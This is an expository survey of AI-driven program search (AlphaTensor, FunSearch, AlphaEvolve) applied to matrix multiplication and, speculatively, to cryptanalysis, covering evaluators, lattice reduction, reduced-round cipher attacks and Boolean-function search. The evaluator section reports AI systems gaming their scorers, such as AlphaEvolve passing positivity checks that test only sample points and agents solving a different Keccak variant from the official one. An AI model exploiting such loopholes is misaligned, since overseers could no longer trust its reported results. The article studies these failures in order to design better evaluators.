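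AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it got no lower than Strassen's 49, though it found more than 14,000 different methods with 49, where people had known only one. It also reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Users must choose the allowed coefficients in advance, for example the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so AlphaTensor cannot find a better method that needs other coefficients.

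### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, searches for programs that build a mathematical object instead of searching for the object directly. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line. Three different points are on a line if their coordinates in each position add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, but adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set in each dimension, but know its exact size only up to dimension 6.

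The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It gives every point a priority, sorts the points, and goes down the list adding each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The result is always a valid cap set, so the evaluator only counts its points. The language model writes only the short function that sets the priorities. The first version of that function gives every point a priority of 0.

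In each round, FunSearch shows the model two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and the model writes a new one. The evaluator runs it and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Periodically, it deletes the weaker half of the populations and restarts them from copies of the best survivors, which keeps the search from settling too early on one idea. The experiments used about a million samples from Codey, a Google coding model with no special training for the problem.

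FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the whole space has 6,561 points. The previous record was 496. In dimensions 3 to 7 it matched the best known sizes, which are the largest possible up to dimension 6.

The team also studied how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. For large n it has roughly C^n points, and the best proven lower bound on C was 2.2180. Mathematicians can prove such bounds with "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found one that raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed from the program that it treated four groups of three coordinates alike, and they confirmed that the set had this symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still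 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended program search to whole files of code. FunSearch changes one function of 10 to 20 lines and uses millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples, from stronger models. Its evaluator can run for hours on many machines. One round works like this:

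1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any instructions or research papers that the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model replies with changes to particular lines.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program on easy tests and, if it does well, on harder ones.
5. The program and its scores go into the database.

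For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for multiplication methods. The program started as a standard numerical optimiser, which guesses the coefficients of a fixed number of products and adjusts them gradually until the error disappears. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for coefficients far from a whole or half number, and other adjustments. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it by the fewest products it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the final method would be exact.

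One of these optimisers found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve also set records for 13 other sizes, most of them rectangular. It only matched the existing records for 3×3 matrices (23 multiplications) and 5×5 matrices (93), and the minimum is still unknown for both sizes.

### Older methods and quick improvements

Headlines about the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years left out a condition. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. Shmuel Winograd's method from the 1960s rests on the identity

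x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused across a whole row or column of the answer. The total for 4×4 matrices is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity holds only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true for numbers and usually false for matrices, so Winograd's method can't be applied to blocks and does not lower the exponent. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method does work on blocks, which is the harder problem.

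Other researchers soon improved on both systems' results. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its 96 products for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 to 95. They then developed a search that starts from a correct method and makes small changes that keep it correct, until two products merge into one. Moosbauer and Michael Poole used this approach, without a language model, to reach the 93 products that AlphaEvolve could only match.

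In June 2025, about a month after the AlphaEvolve announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-product method that needs no complex numbers. It works in any number system that allows division by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, but AlphaTensor's 47-product method covers that case.

Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve have appeared. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so program search doesn't depend on Google's software.

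### Small methods and the exponent ω

A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with R products gives the exponent log R / log 4, which is 2.807 for 49 products, 2.792 for 48 and 2.777 for 47. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the 48-product method, applied recursively six times, uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, not counting additions.

A method that multiplies an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix using R products also gives an upper bound on the exponent: ω ≤ 3 log R / log(mnp). By this formula, only three of AlphaEvolve's 14 records beat Strassen's exponent: 48 products for 4×4, 54 for 3×4 times 4×6 (2.798), and 63 for 3×4 times 4×7 (2.805). The other 11 are still useful for multiplying matrices of their own sizes.

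People had reached similar exponents by hand long before. Victor Pan's 1978 technique gave about 2.79, according to *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024). Theorists then reached much lower exponents by starting from calculations other than matrix products. They look for one that needs unusually few operations, take a very large number of copies of it, and prove that the copies together contain large matrix products.

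In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) explains this with an example Strassen published in 1987. It consists of two small matrix products that share their outputs. For a size q that Strassen could choose, q + 1 multiplications can compute it to any desired accuracy. If the two pieces fitted together into one larger matrix product, the exponent would be 3 log(q + 1) / log(2q), or about 2.32 for q = 3. They don't fit, because an index that numbers rows in one piece numbers columns in the other. Strassen's "laser method" avoids the problem by discarding enough pieces that the rest no longer overlap. This loses some of the gain, and the exponent he obtained was 2.479.

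In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound to 2.3755 by applying a refined laser method to a better starting calculation. For more than three decades after that, researchers improved the bound by analysing the same calculation more closely, but lowered it by less than 0.005 in total. In *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), Alman, Duan and colleagues reached 2.371339 by reducing the search for the best bound to an optimisation problem, one so large that their software could take days over a single value. In 2026, Dupont and colleagues used machine learning and newer optimisation techniques to solve a bigger version of the problem, which lowered the bound to 2.371177. Computers can also help with asymptotic theory, then, once people have turned a question about infinitely many sizes into a finite one.

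The largest recent advance came from three 2026 OpenAI preprints, which lower the bound to 2.25. Li formulates their central step as an "untwisting lemma". With enough copies, the mismatched pieces can be made to fit at negligible extra cost. The lemma immediately gives the missing 2.32 when applied to Strassen's 1987 example, and it gives 2.25 when polynomial multiplication is the starting calculation. The earlier approach could not have reached 2.25, because a 2015 theorem showed that a broad version of the laser method cannot bring the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation below 2.3078. Li, who works at Columbia University, gives a shorter proof of the new bound, which is some reassurance that it is correct.

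| Year | Result | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen, 7 products for 2×2 | 2.807 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.79 |
| 1987 | Strassen, laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor, 47 products for 4×4 | 2.777 (modulo 2 only) |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 48 products for 4×4 | 2.792 |
| 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
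| 2026 | OpenAI preprints | 2.25 |

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve came nowhere near the best exponents, but they were solving a different problem. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theoretical work doesn't produce practical algorithms, whereas a programmer can use a method with 47 or 48 products. The comparison still matters for codebreaking, because the great advances in factoring were changes of exponent, and for matrices such changes have come from new proofs. Li cites OpenAI itself as the author of the preprints, so the latest of these proofs can't simply be counted as human theory, though it is still a very different kind of result from a list of 48 products.

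### From examples to general constructions

Researchers can sometimes turn the examples these search systems find into general algorithms. AlphaTensor also looked for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor's researchers saw a pattern in its solutions for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size n, and proved that the resulting algorithm works. It uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the previous method, and for large n no method can do significantly better.

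FunSearch also found general rules for packing. The task is to put items into as few equal-sized bins as possible, choosing a bin for each item as it arrives. A common rule, "best fit", uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules tend to do this only when the fit is very tight, to avoid leaving small gaps that nothing can fill. The team developed one rule on small cases and tested it on larger ones, where its lead over best fit grew. On the largest set it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit. This evidence comes from tests, and there is no proof for every size.

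Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, asked AlphaEvolve for general constructions directly. In what they call "generalizer mode", the program must handle any size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. One problem was to find small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in finite geometries. AlphaEvolve found a construction for the general case. The researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which proved it correct and derived a formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into a formal one in Lean. A construction for the related Nikodym problem inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the four co-authors of the 2025 study.

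All of these results needed an argument to extend them from the sizes tested to the sizes that mattered. For matrix multiplication methods and admissible sets, a known theorem turns one good example into a result about all large sizes. No such theorem is known for factoring, so a program that is fast on 60-bit numbers could be useless on 2,048-bit numbers.

### Ties, failures and the effort of setting up

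The published records come from a much larger number of attempts. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%. Many of the matched results may already be the best possible. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering the bound in a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

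Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, with similar results. It rediscovered the best known construction in most cases, improved it in several and failed to reach it in others. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists an optimal arrangement of tiles for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem among AlphaEvolve's successes. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with ordinary methods. They were more impressed by the range of problems that AlphaEvolve could handle with little specialist help.

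Most of these runs used "search mode", in which each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One slow reply from the language model can start a fast conventional search through millions of candidates. On one easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars. But the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions for the Nikodym problem, where ideas mattered more.

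The method works best when small improvements earn slightly higher scores, because the search can then improve step by step. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled without such a score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had similarly said that FunSearch needs a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress, and a program with one part that can be isolated and changed. They gave theorem proving as a task that didn't qualify, because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

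Reported setup times for AlphaEvolve vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Many of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems came with a natural score, such as the number of points in a set. Speed is also easy to measure. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a technique for computing on encrypted data, and its evaluator only had to compare programs for a known calculation.

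## Can a cryptanalytic algorithm be scored automatically and cheaply?

A program search keeps the programs its evaluator scores highly, so it will find better attacks only if better attacks get better scores. The details of the search seem to matter less. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 search strategies on equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a single Python script that called a language model once per round broke ten circle-packing records for $28. Circle packing is ideal for such a search because a computer can check almost instantly whether circles overlap.

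To be useful in cryptanalysis, an evaluator has to:

- run fast enough to score thousands of programs
- give partial credit to a program that is on the right track
- give no credit to a program that exploits a loophole
- rank programs in the order they would have at real key sizes

The HAWK attack is already slow to score. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's code takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or 355 core-hours, to recover one key of the small version of HAWK. Scoring a thousand variants by recovering a key with each would take 40 core-years. Some searches save the slow test for promising candidates. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), for example, describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes that checks candidates in three tiers.

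Partial credit often depends on how the researcher defines the score. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. They could have counted the cylinders that touch, but AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between them, which can improve before any new pair touches. Cipher designers try to make scores like this impossible. If 127 of the 128 bits in a guessed AES key are right, the decrypted message looks as random as if every bit were wrong.

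AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in some evaluators. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is positive by checking only selected points, and a program can then pass with a function that is negative between them. A factoring evaluator could have similar flaws. If it reuses the same test numbers, a program can store their factors. If its primes are too close together, as 83 and 97 are, a program can score well by looking for a difference of two squares, which almost never works on a properly generated RSA key. Generating new random primes for each evaluation prevents both problems.

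Problems with test size are harder to fix. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve used tricks that happen to work for small primes to slightly improve on a published construction, even though the evaluator had tested the result on a wide range of primes.

### Factoring and the small-input trap

An evaluator for factoring is easy to write. It multiplies two random primes, times the program as it factors the product, and checks the answer with one multiplication. If the product is 60 bits long, a good program factors it in a fraction of a second.

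The winner at this size would be something like Pollard's rho method, which John Pollard published in 1975. It starts from a small number and repeatedly squares it, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by n. For n = 8,051, starting from 2, this gives 2, 5, 26, 677, 7474, 2839, 871. If p is a prime factor of n, the remainders of these numbers modulo p start to repeat after roughly √p steps. Here 677 and 871 both leave 95 when divided by 97. Their difference, 194, is therefore a multiple of 97, and Euclid's algorithm finds 97 as the greatest common divisor of 194 and 8,051. A program can find such a pair without being given p by subtracting each term from the one twice as far along and computing the greatest common divisor of the difference and n.

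The table gives the approximate number of steps when n has two prime factors of equal length. The figures for the two sieves come from the L-notation formulas without their o(1) terms. A step means something different in each method, so small differences are not meaningful.

| Method | 60 bits | 100 digits | 130 digits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard's rho, √p | 2^15 | 2^83 | 2^108 | 2^512 |
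| Quadratic sieve | 2^18 | 2^51 | 2^60 | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | 2^23 | 2^53 | 2^59 | 2^117 |

Ranking factoring algorithms by speed at 60 bits gives the exact reverse of their ranking at 2,048 bits. In practice, the number field sieve overtakes the quadratic sieve at around 100 digits, so an evaluator that used smaller numbers would discard the best algorithm for large ones. Even a well-tuned program needs hours of processor time to factor a 100-digit number, which is a lot when there are several thousand candidates to test.

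One possible remedy is to time each program at several input sizes and score how slowly the time grows. According to the formulas, going from 60 bits to 100 digits multiplies the work of the quadratic sieve by about 2^33 and that of the number field sieve by about 2^30, so in principle this score could correctly rank the number field sieve higher. But real timings at small sizes include a lot of overhead, which would make a difference this small hard to detect. A program could also improve its score by wasting time on small inputs.

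It is also hard to give partial credit automatically. The number field sieve has several stages, from choosing a polynomial to taking a square root in a number field. If any stage is missing, the program factors nothing and scores zero. People worked on the method for years before it set records for factoring general numbers, because they had estimated on paper that it would eventually outperform other methods.

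An evaluator can do much more once the method is fixed. For a full-size number, it can run the relation-collecting step on a small sample of the search range, count the relations, and estimate how long the whole job would take. It can also estimate how good a polynomial is in well under a second. Record-setting teams already choose parameters with tests like these. Program search could use the same tests to tune a number field sieve at real key sizes. But the tests compare only versions of one method, so they would not lead the search from one method to the next.

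### Lattice reduction

Lattice attacks give a smoother score. Their main tool is BKZ, an algorithm that starts with a set of long vectors describing a lattice and gradually replaces them with shorter ones. It works on blocks of β dimensions, finding the shortest vector in each block and using it to improve the whole set. A larger β gives shorter vectors but takes exponentially longer. *NoMod* (2025) models the total running time as a constant times the dimension of the lattice times the time for one block.

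Researchers score the result of lattice reduction by the root Hermite factor, δ. In a lattice of dimension d, the shortest vector found has length δ^d times a unit that depends on how densely the lattice points are packed, so a smaller δ is better. The score is hard to fake because anyone can check that the vector belongs to the lattice and measure its length.

To predict δ at block sizes too large to run, cryptographers commonly use a formula from Yuanmi Chen's 2013 thesis:

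δ = ((πβ)^(1/β) × β / (2πe))^(1 / (2(β − 1)))

*Discovering New Problems for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) includes measurements at small block sizes, which we can compare with it:

| Block size β | Measured δ | δ from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0186 | 1.0096 |
| 30 | 1.0161 | 1.0124 |
| 40 | 1.0143 | 1.0125 |
| 50 | 1.0128 | 1.0121 |
| 60 | 1.0119 | 1.0115 |

The formula is meant for block sizes above about 50. Below that it is badly wrong, and even gives a better result for β = 20 than for β = 60. At β = 60 the measured value matches what the formula gives for β = 53. This error is modest, about 2 bits of running time if the time to process a block grows like 2^(0.292β), as it does for the best sieving algorithms.

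Predictions for a complete attack can be even less accurate. The same paper tests a lattice attack on a decoding problem and scores it by how closely the answer lines up with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. In one large case, the model predicted that replacing a weak reduction algorithm with BKZ at block size 50 would raise the score from 0.081 to 0.087, but the measured score fell from 0.065 to 0.046.

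Testing on small inputs can also give misleading scores for BKZ. The two main ways to find the shortest vector in a block are enumeration, which tries combinations of the basis vectors systematically, and sieving, which collects a huge number of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs of them to get shorter ones. *Asymptotics of Random-Lattice Enumeration* (2026) gives the size of the full enumeration tree as n^(cn), which eventually outgrows any exponential such as 2^(0.292n). Yet enumeration is faster in blocks of up to roughly 60 dimensions, and it long dominated the public table of shortest-vector records. An evaluator that tested only block size 40 would score enumeration higher, but attacks on ML-KEM need block sizes of several hundred.

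Published attempts to evolve sieving, enumeration or pruning code with a language model are hard to find. The closest experiment, in *Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2026), trained a neural network instead. It started from LLL, a fast but weak reduction algorithm from 1982. LLL goes through a list of vectors, subtracts multiples of earlier vectors from later ones, and swaps neighbours according to a fixed rule. The experiment turned this into a game with four moves: go up the list, go down, swap, or subtract. The network learned by playing the game with the help of a tree search, as AlphaTensor did. It got a reward for each move that brought the vectors closer to being short and perpendicular.

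The network was trained only on lattices with 16 basis vectors and then tested on larger ones. With 64 vectors it reached δ = 1.0149, compared with 1.0171 for LLL and 1.0125 for BKZ with block size 20. The learned strategy therefore transferred to lattices four times as large and closed about half the gap between LLL and BKZ. It also used fewer operations on the vectors than LLL, but that count excludes moves up and down the list of vectors and the computation needed to run the network. The experiment is good evidence that reduction quality works as a score, but much weaker evidence of a faster attack.

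### Reduced-round ciphers

An evaluator can score an attack on a weakened cipher by running it against a random test key. The attack may recover the key, or it may only distinguish the cipher's output from random data. The evaluator can give a distinguisher partial credit, since its success rate can rise gradually. If some combination of output bits is 0 with probability 1/2 + ε, detecting this bias takes roughly 1/ε² samples, or about a million when ε is one in a thousand.

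The signal usually becomes much weaker with each extra round. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and predicts how that difference changes from round to round. This sequence of predicted differences is called a differential trail. In AES, each byte that differs goes through the substitution table as predicted with a probability of at most 2^−6. The AES designers proved that any trail has at least 5 such bytes over two rounds, 9 over three and 25 over four. A trail's probability is therefore at most 2^−30, 2^−54 and 2^−150, respectively. At a billion encryptions a second, finding a pair that follows a two-round trail could take only a second or two. Three rounds could take more than a year, and four would require more message pairs than exist. A search for AES trails that relied on experiments would therefore get almost no feedback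 after the second round.

Anthropic's seven-round attack uses a different technique, meet-in-the-middle, and its improvement came from removing a step that guessed among 256 possibilities. The attack takes 2^89 operations, too many for anyone to run it and see whether it works. An evaluator could only use the claimed operation count, and language models often get such counts wrong.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, report that when models design attacks on paper, they miscount the attacker's free choices and leave out part of the attack's complexity. They instead have a team of AI agents design an attack small enough to run, within a limit such as 2^32, 2^40 or 2^52 operations depending on the hardware, and then run it. Once it works, the agents try a harder version with more rounds or a larger state. Each test is pass or fail, so partial credit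 comes from how hard a version the agents can break.

The agents attacked hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint, and a short program can check one in a fraction of a second. The team's most prominent result is a collision for a six-round version of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, with a 160-bit fingerprint, a contest problem open since 2011. The attack took about 2^49.5 calls to the function, compared with about 2^80 for the generic method. The agents also found a collision in a hash function built from seven-round AES, in 9 seconds on a laptop. That attack took about 2^32 operations, compared with a best previous estimate of 2^56. In this kind of collision the attacker can choose the key, so it doesn't help anyone read AES-encrypted messages.

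Liu and colleagues list 13 results and put the language-model costs at less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. Their report is a preview, but anyone can check the collisions. The agents read papers, argue about the mathematics and write their own solvers, so this isn't program search in the sense of AlphaEvolve. It still shows how far a working attack can serve as the test of an idea.

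Even here, the agents sometimes solved a different problem from the one they were given. Keccak adds a different constant in each round, and the contest specifies which ones to use. Two of the 13 results use constants from later in the sequence, and the team labels them separately. A checker that accepted any starting point in the sequence would have counted them as solutions to the official problems. The team has other agents check for this, and doesn't let them see the discussion or reuse the attackers' code.

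### Counting the cost without running the attack

Some attacks take too much computation to run, but their probability of success is easy to estimate. A program can multiply the probabilities along a differential trail without encrypting anything, so a search can score trails far longer than any experiment could detect. The estimate assumes that the rounds behave independently, and it can be wrong when they don't.

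Quantum circuits can also be scored automatically. Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography by repeatedly adding points on the curve, and the circuit for a single addition accounts for much of the computing resources it needs. In *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents competed to improve this circuit for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. An evaluator checked each circuit posted to a public leaderboard and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of resource-intensive gates. By late July 2026, participants had cut the score by 86.1%, to about 1.5 billion. The best circuit used 1,151 qubits and scored less than half as much as one that Google had reported but not published.

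This evaluator measured circuits for the real 256-bit curve, so it avoided the small-input trap. However, it simplified the task by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data, and Long and colleagues had to build a modified circuit for the version of Shor's algorithm they intended to use. An attacker would still need a large quantum computer, but the count gives a fairly good estimate of its size.

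TIME (2026) reports a related case at the company Oratomic, where researchers were designing an atomic quantum computer that needs far fewer atoms. One of them, Robert Huang, said their key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse". He tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool similar to AlphaEvolve, expecting nothing useful, and the results surprised him.

### Asymptotic claims

Only a proof, not a set of timings, can establish how an algorithm behaves as keys grow without limit. A formal proof checker such as Lean could then serve as the evaluator. Because the theorem would cover every key size, an algorithm could not score well by being fast only on small inputs.

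A proven exponent is also a number that a search can try to lower. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in 2^(0.6039n) Time via Mid-point Hessian* (2026) includes a simpler algorithm with a proven running time of 2^(1.463n), well above the figure in its title. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (2026) claims an exponent lower than both. An unfinished proof is harder to score, since one missing a single step may be nearly complete or beyond repair.

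Automatic checking also works only where the necessary mathematics has already been formalised. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaProof to formalise a proof about Kakeya sets in three dimensions. The four-dimensional case involved elliptic curves, which made the proof too hard for AlphaProof. That case also had no exact formula to compare with computed examples, so the researchers checked it by hand.

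A proof checker would also have rejected some of the best algorithms in cryptanalysis. The number field sieve factored record-sized numbers for decades without a proof of its running time. *GAUGE* (2026) records that published improvements lowered the running-time exponent of lattice sieving from 0.415 to 0.292 between 2008 and 2016, with no further reduction for nine years. At block size 637, the drop from 0.415 to 0.292 removes 78 bits of security. These exponents came from heuristic arguments about how random vectors behave, and it was only in September 2026 that *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (2026) claimed a proof of the 0.292 figure for random lattices.

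The proof of this ten-year-old idea came last. When the idea was new, specialists judged it by a plausible calculation that rested on unproven assumptions, and by supporting experiments in small dimensions. A language model can attempt the same kind of calculation, but no automatic evaluator can reliably determine whether its assumptions are reasonable.

### What program search can reach

Program search therefore suits the parts of cryptanalysis where someone has already settled the overall method. It could tune the relation-collecting step of a number field sieve, choose which branches to skip in lattice enumeration, look for differential trails, or shrink quantum circuits. It could also improve attacks on reduced-round ciphers, provided the attacks take no more than perhaps 2^50 operations. The search gets much less useful feedback when an idea does worse than existing methods at every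 size small enough to test, or when an attack takes too much computation to run and the resources it would need are hard to count.

Georgiev and colleagues reach a similar view of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. They find it very good at getting results from known ideas when nobody had spent the time to find the right combination, but probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new insight. In one experiment on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve stayed well short of the best known size until they told it that a better construction existed. It then improved at once and eventually matched the known result. Liu and colleagues likewise tell their agents to assume that a practical attack exists. If that assumption is false, a search for a reduced-round collision only wastes computing time, but a model looking for a new factoring algorithm may produce a convincing argument with a mistake that somebody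 has to find.

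## What has automated search achieved for Boolean functions and S-boxes?

Many ciphers contain an S-box, a table that replaces one group of bits with another, as AES does with each byte. A computer can calculate several exact scores for a full-size S-box in well under a second. Researchers have used such scores for almost three decades to search for good S-boxes and for the simpler Boolean functions inside them. Because these searches began long before program search existed, their results show how much a fast, exact evaluator can achieve without it.

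### Measuring nonlinearity

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2^n inputs. The simplest functions are affine, meaning they XOR some of the input bits (add them modulo 2, written ⊕) and may then flip the result. Anyone who knows school algebra could break a cipher made only of affine functions, so attackers look for affine functions that agree as often as possible with the ones a cipher actually uses. The nonlinearity of a function is the smallest number of truth-table entries that must change to make it affine.

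Take the majority function of three bits, which returns 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1:

| Input xyz | Majority | x | x ⊕ y | x ⊕ y ⊕ z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreements minus disagreements | | 4 | 0 | −4 |

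The last row contains three values of the Walsh transform. In general, for each selection a of input bits,

W(a) = sum over all x of (−1)^(f(x) ⊕ a·x)

where a·x is the XOR of the selected bits. For majority, W is 4 for each single bit, 0 for each pair, −4 for all three bits and 0 for the empty selection. A negative value means that the function agrees more often with the flipped version. The nonlinearity is 2^(n−1) minus half the largest |W(a)|, which here is 4 − 2 = 2. Changing the entries for 011 and 100 does turn majority into x.

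The squares of the Walsh values always add up to 2^(2n), or 64 in this example, so they cannot all be small. The best case is a bent function, whose Walsh values all have the same size, 2^(n/2). Bent functions exist only when n is even. The four-bit function wx ⊕ yz is bent. Its Walsh values are all 4 or −4, so its nonlinearity is 8 − 2 = 6.

A fast version of the transform takes about n × 2^n steps instead of 2^(2n). For nine variables that is 4,608 steps instead of 262,144.

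### Annealing, genetic algorithms and evolved formulas

Simulated annealing starts from a random table and makes small random changes. It accepts every change that improves the score, and accepts a change that worsens the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. The search can therefore leave a poor region early on, but it accepts fewer harmful changes later. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of truth tables, combines pairs of good ones, flips a few bits and discards the weakest.

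Genetic programming evolves formulas, which the computer then expands into truth tables. A short formula can describe an enormous table. *On Counts and Densities of Homogeneous Bent Functions* (2025) mentions evolved bent functions with 24 inputs, whose truth tables have almost 17 million entries. Bent functions of this size are easy to write down, though, because x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ ⊕ … is bent for every even number of inputs. Researchers also evolve constructions, which are rules for turning a good function into a larger one.

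*A Systematic Study on the Design of Odd-Sized Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions* (Carlet, Đurasevic and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on functions of 7, 9, 11 and 13 variables. Genetic programming generally did best, but at nine variables none of the basic algorithms reached a nonlinearity that a more specialized search had achieved in 2006. The choice of representation can matter as much as the algorithm. *Monotone but Exciting* (2026) experimented with functions whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1. One truth-table encoding did poorly at larger sizes, while another stayed competitive.

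### Nine variables and the record of 242

The simple nine-variable function x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ ⊕ x₅x₆ ⊕ x₇x₈ ⊕ x₉ has nonlinearity 240. Early genetic algorithms reached only 236 and simulated annealing 238, though the annealing researchers also wanted the output to respond less predictably to changes in the input. The simple function does poorly on that measure because flipping x₉ always flips its output. A custom heuristic later matched 240, and for years nobody knew whether a higher value was possible.

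There are 2^512 Boolean functions of nine variables. In 2006 Selçuk Kavut, Subhamoy Maitra and Melek Diker Yücel searched only those that are rotation symmetric, meaning that the output stays the same when the input bits shift around in a circle. With three bits, for example, 001, 010 and 100 must all give the same output, as must 011, 101 and 110, which leaves 16 of the 256 functions. With nine bits, 2^60 functions are rotation symmetric. They found one with nonlinearity 241. An efficient exhaustive search then showed that no rotation-symmetric function of nine variables does better.

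Kavut and Yücel (2008), in *9-variable Boolean Functions with Nonlinearity 242 in the Generalized Rotation Class*, relaxed the condition to require symmetry only under rotations by three places and mirror reflections, which left 2^104 functions. The same search algorithm found functions with nonlinearity 242, and a typical run took 77 seconds on a Pentium 4. Kavut and Yücel also sorted all 362,880 permutations of the nine input bits into 30 classes and searched the functions that each class leaves unchanged. Several classes also yielded functions with nonlinearity 242.

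| Variables | Quadratic functions reach | Best known | Upper bound | Source of the best known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 240 | 242 | 244 | Search in a symmetric class |
| 11 | 992 | 996 | 1,000 | Built from the nine-variable function |
| 13 | 4,032 | 4,040 | 4,050 | Built from the nine-variable function |
| 15 | 16,256 | 16,276 | 16,292 | Algebra and search, 1983 |

The values for 9, 11 and 13 variables were still the best known in the 2025 survey by Carlet and colleagues. The 11-variable function is the 9-variable one plus the product of two new input bits. The 15-variable record also came from a symmetric class, which Nick Patterson and Douglas Wiedemann searched using combinatorial arguments.

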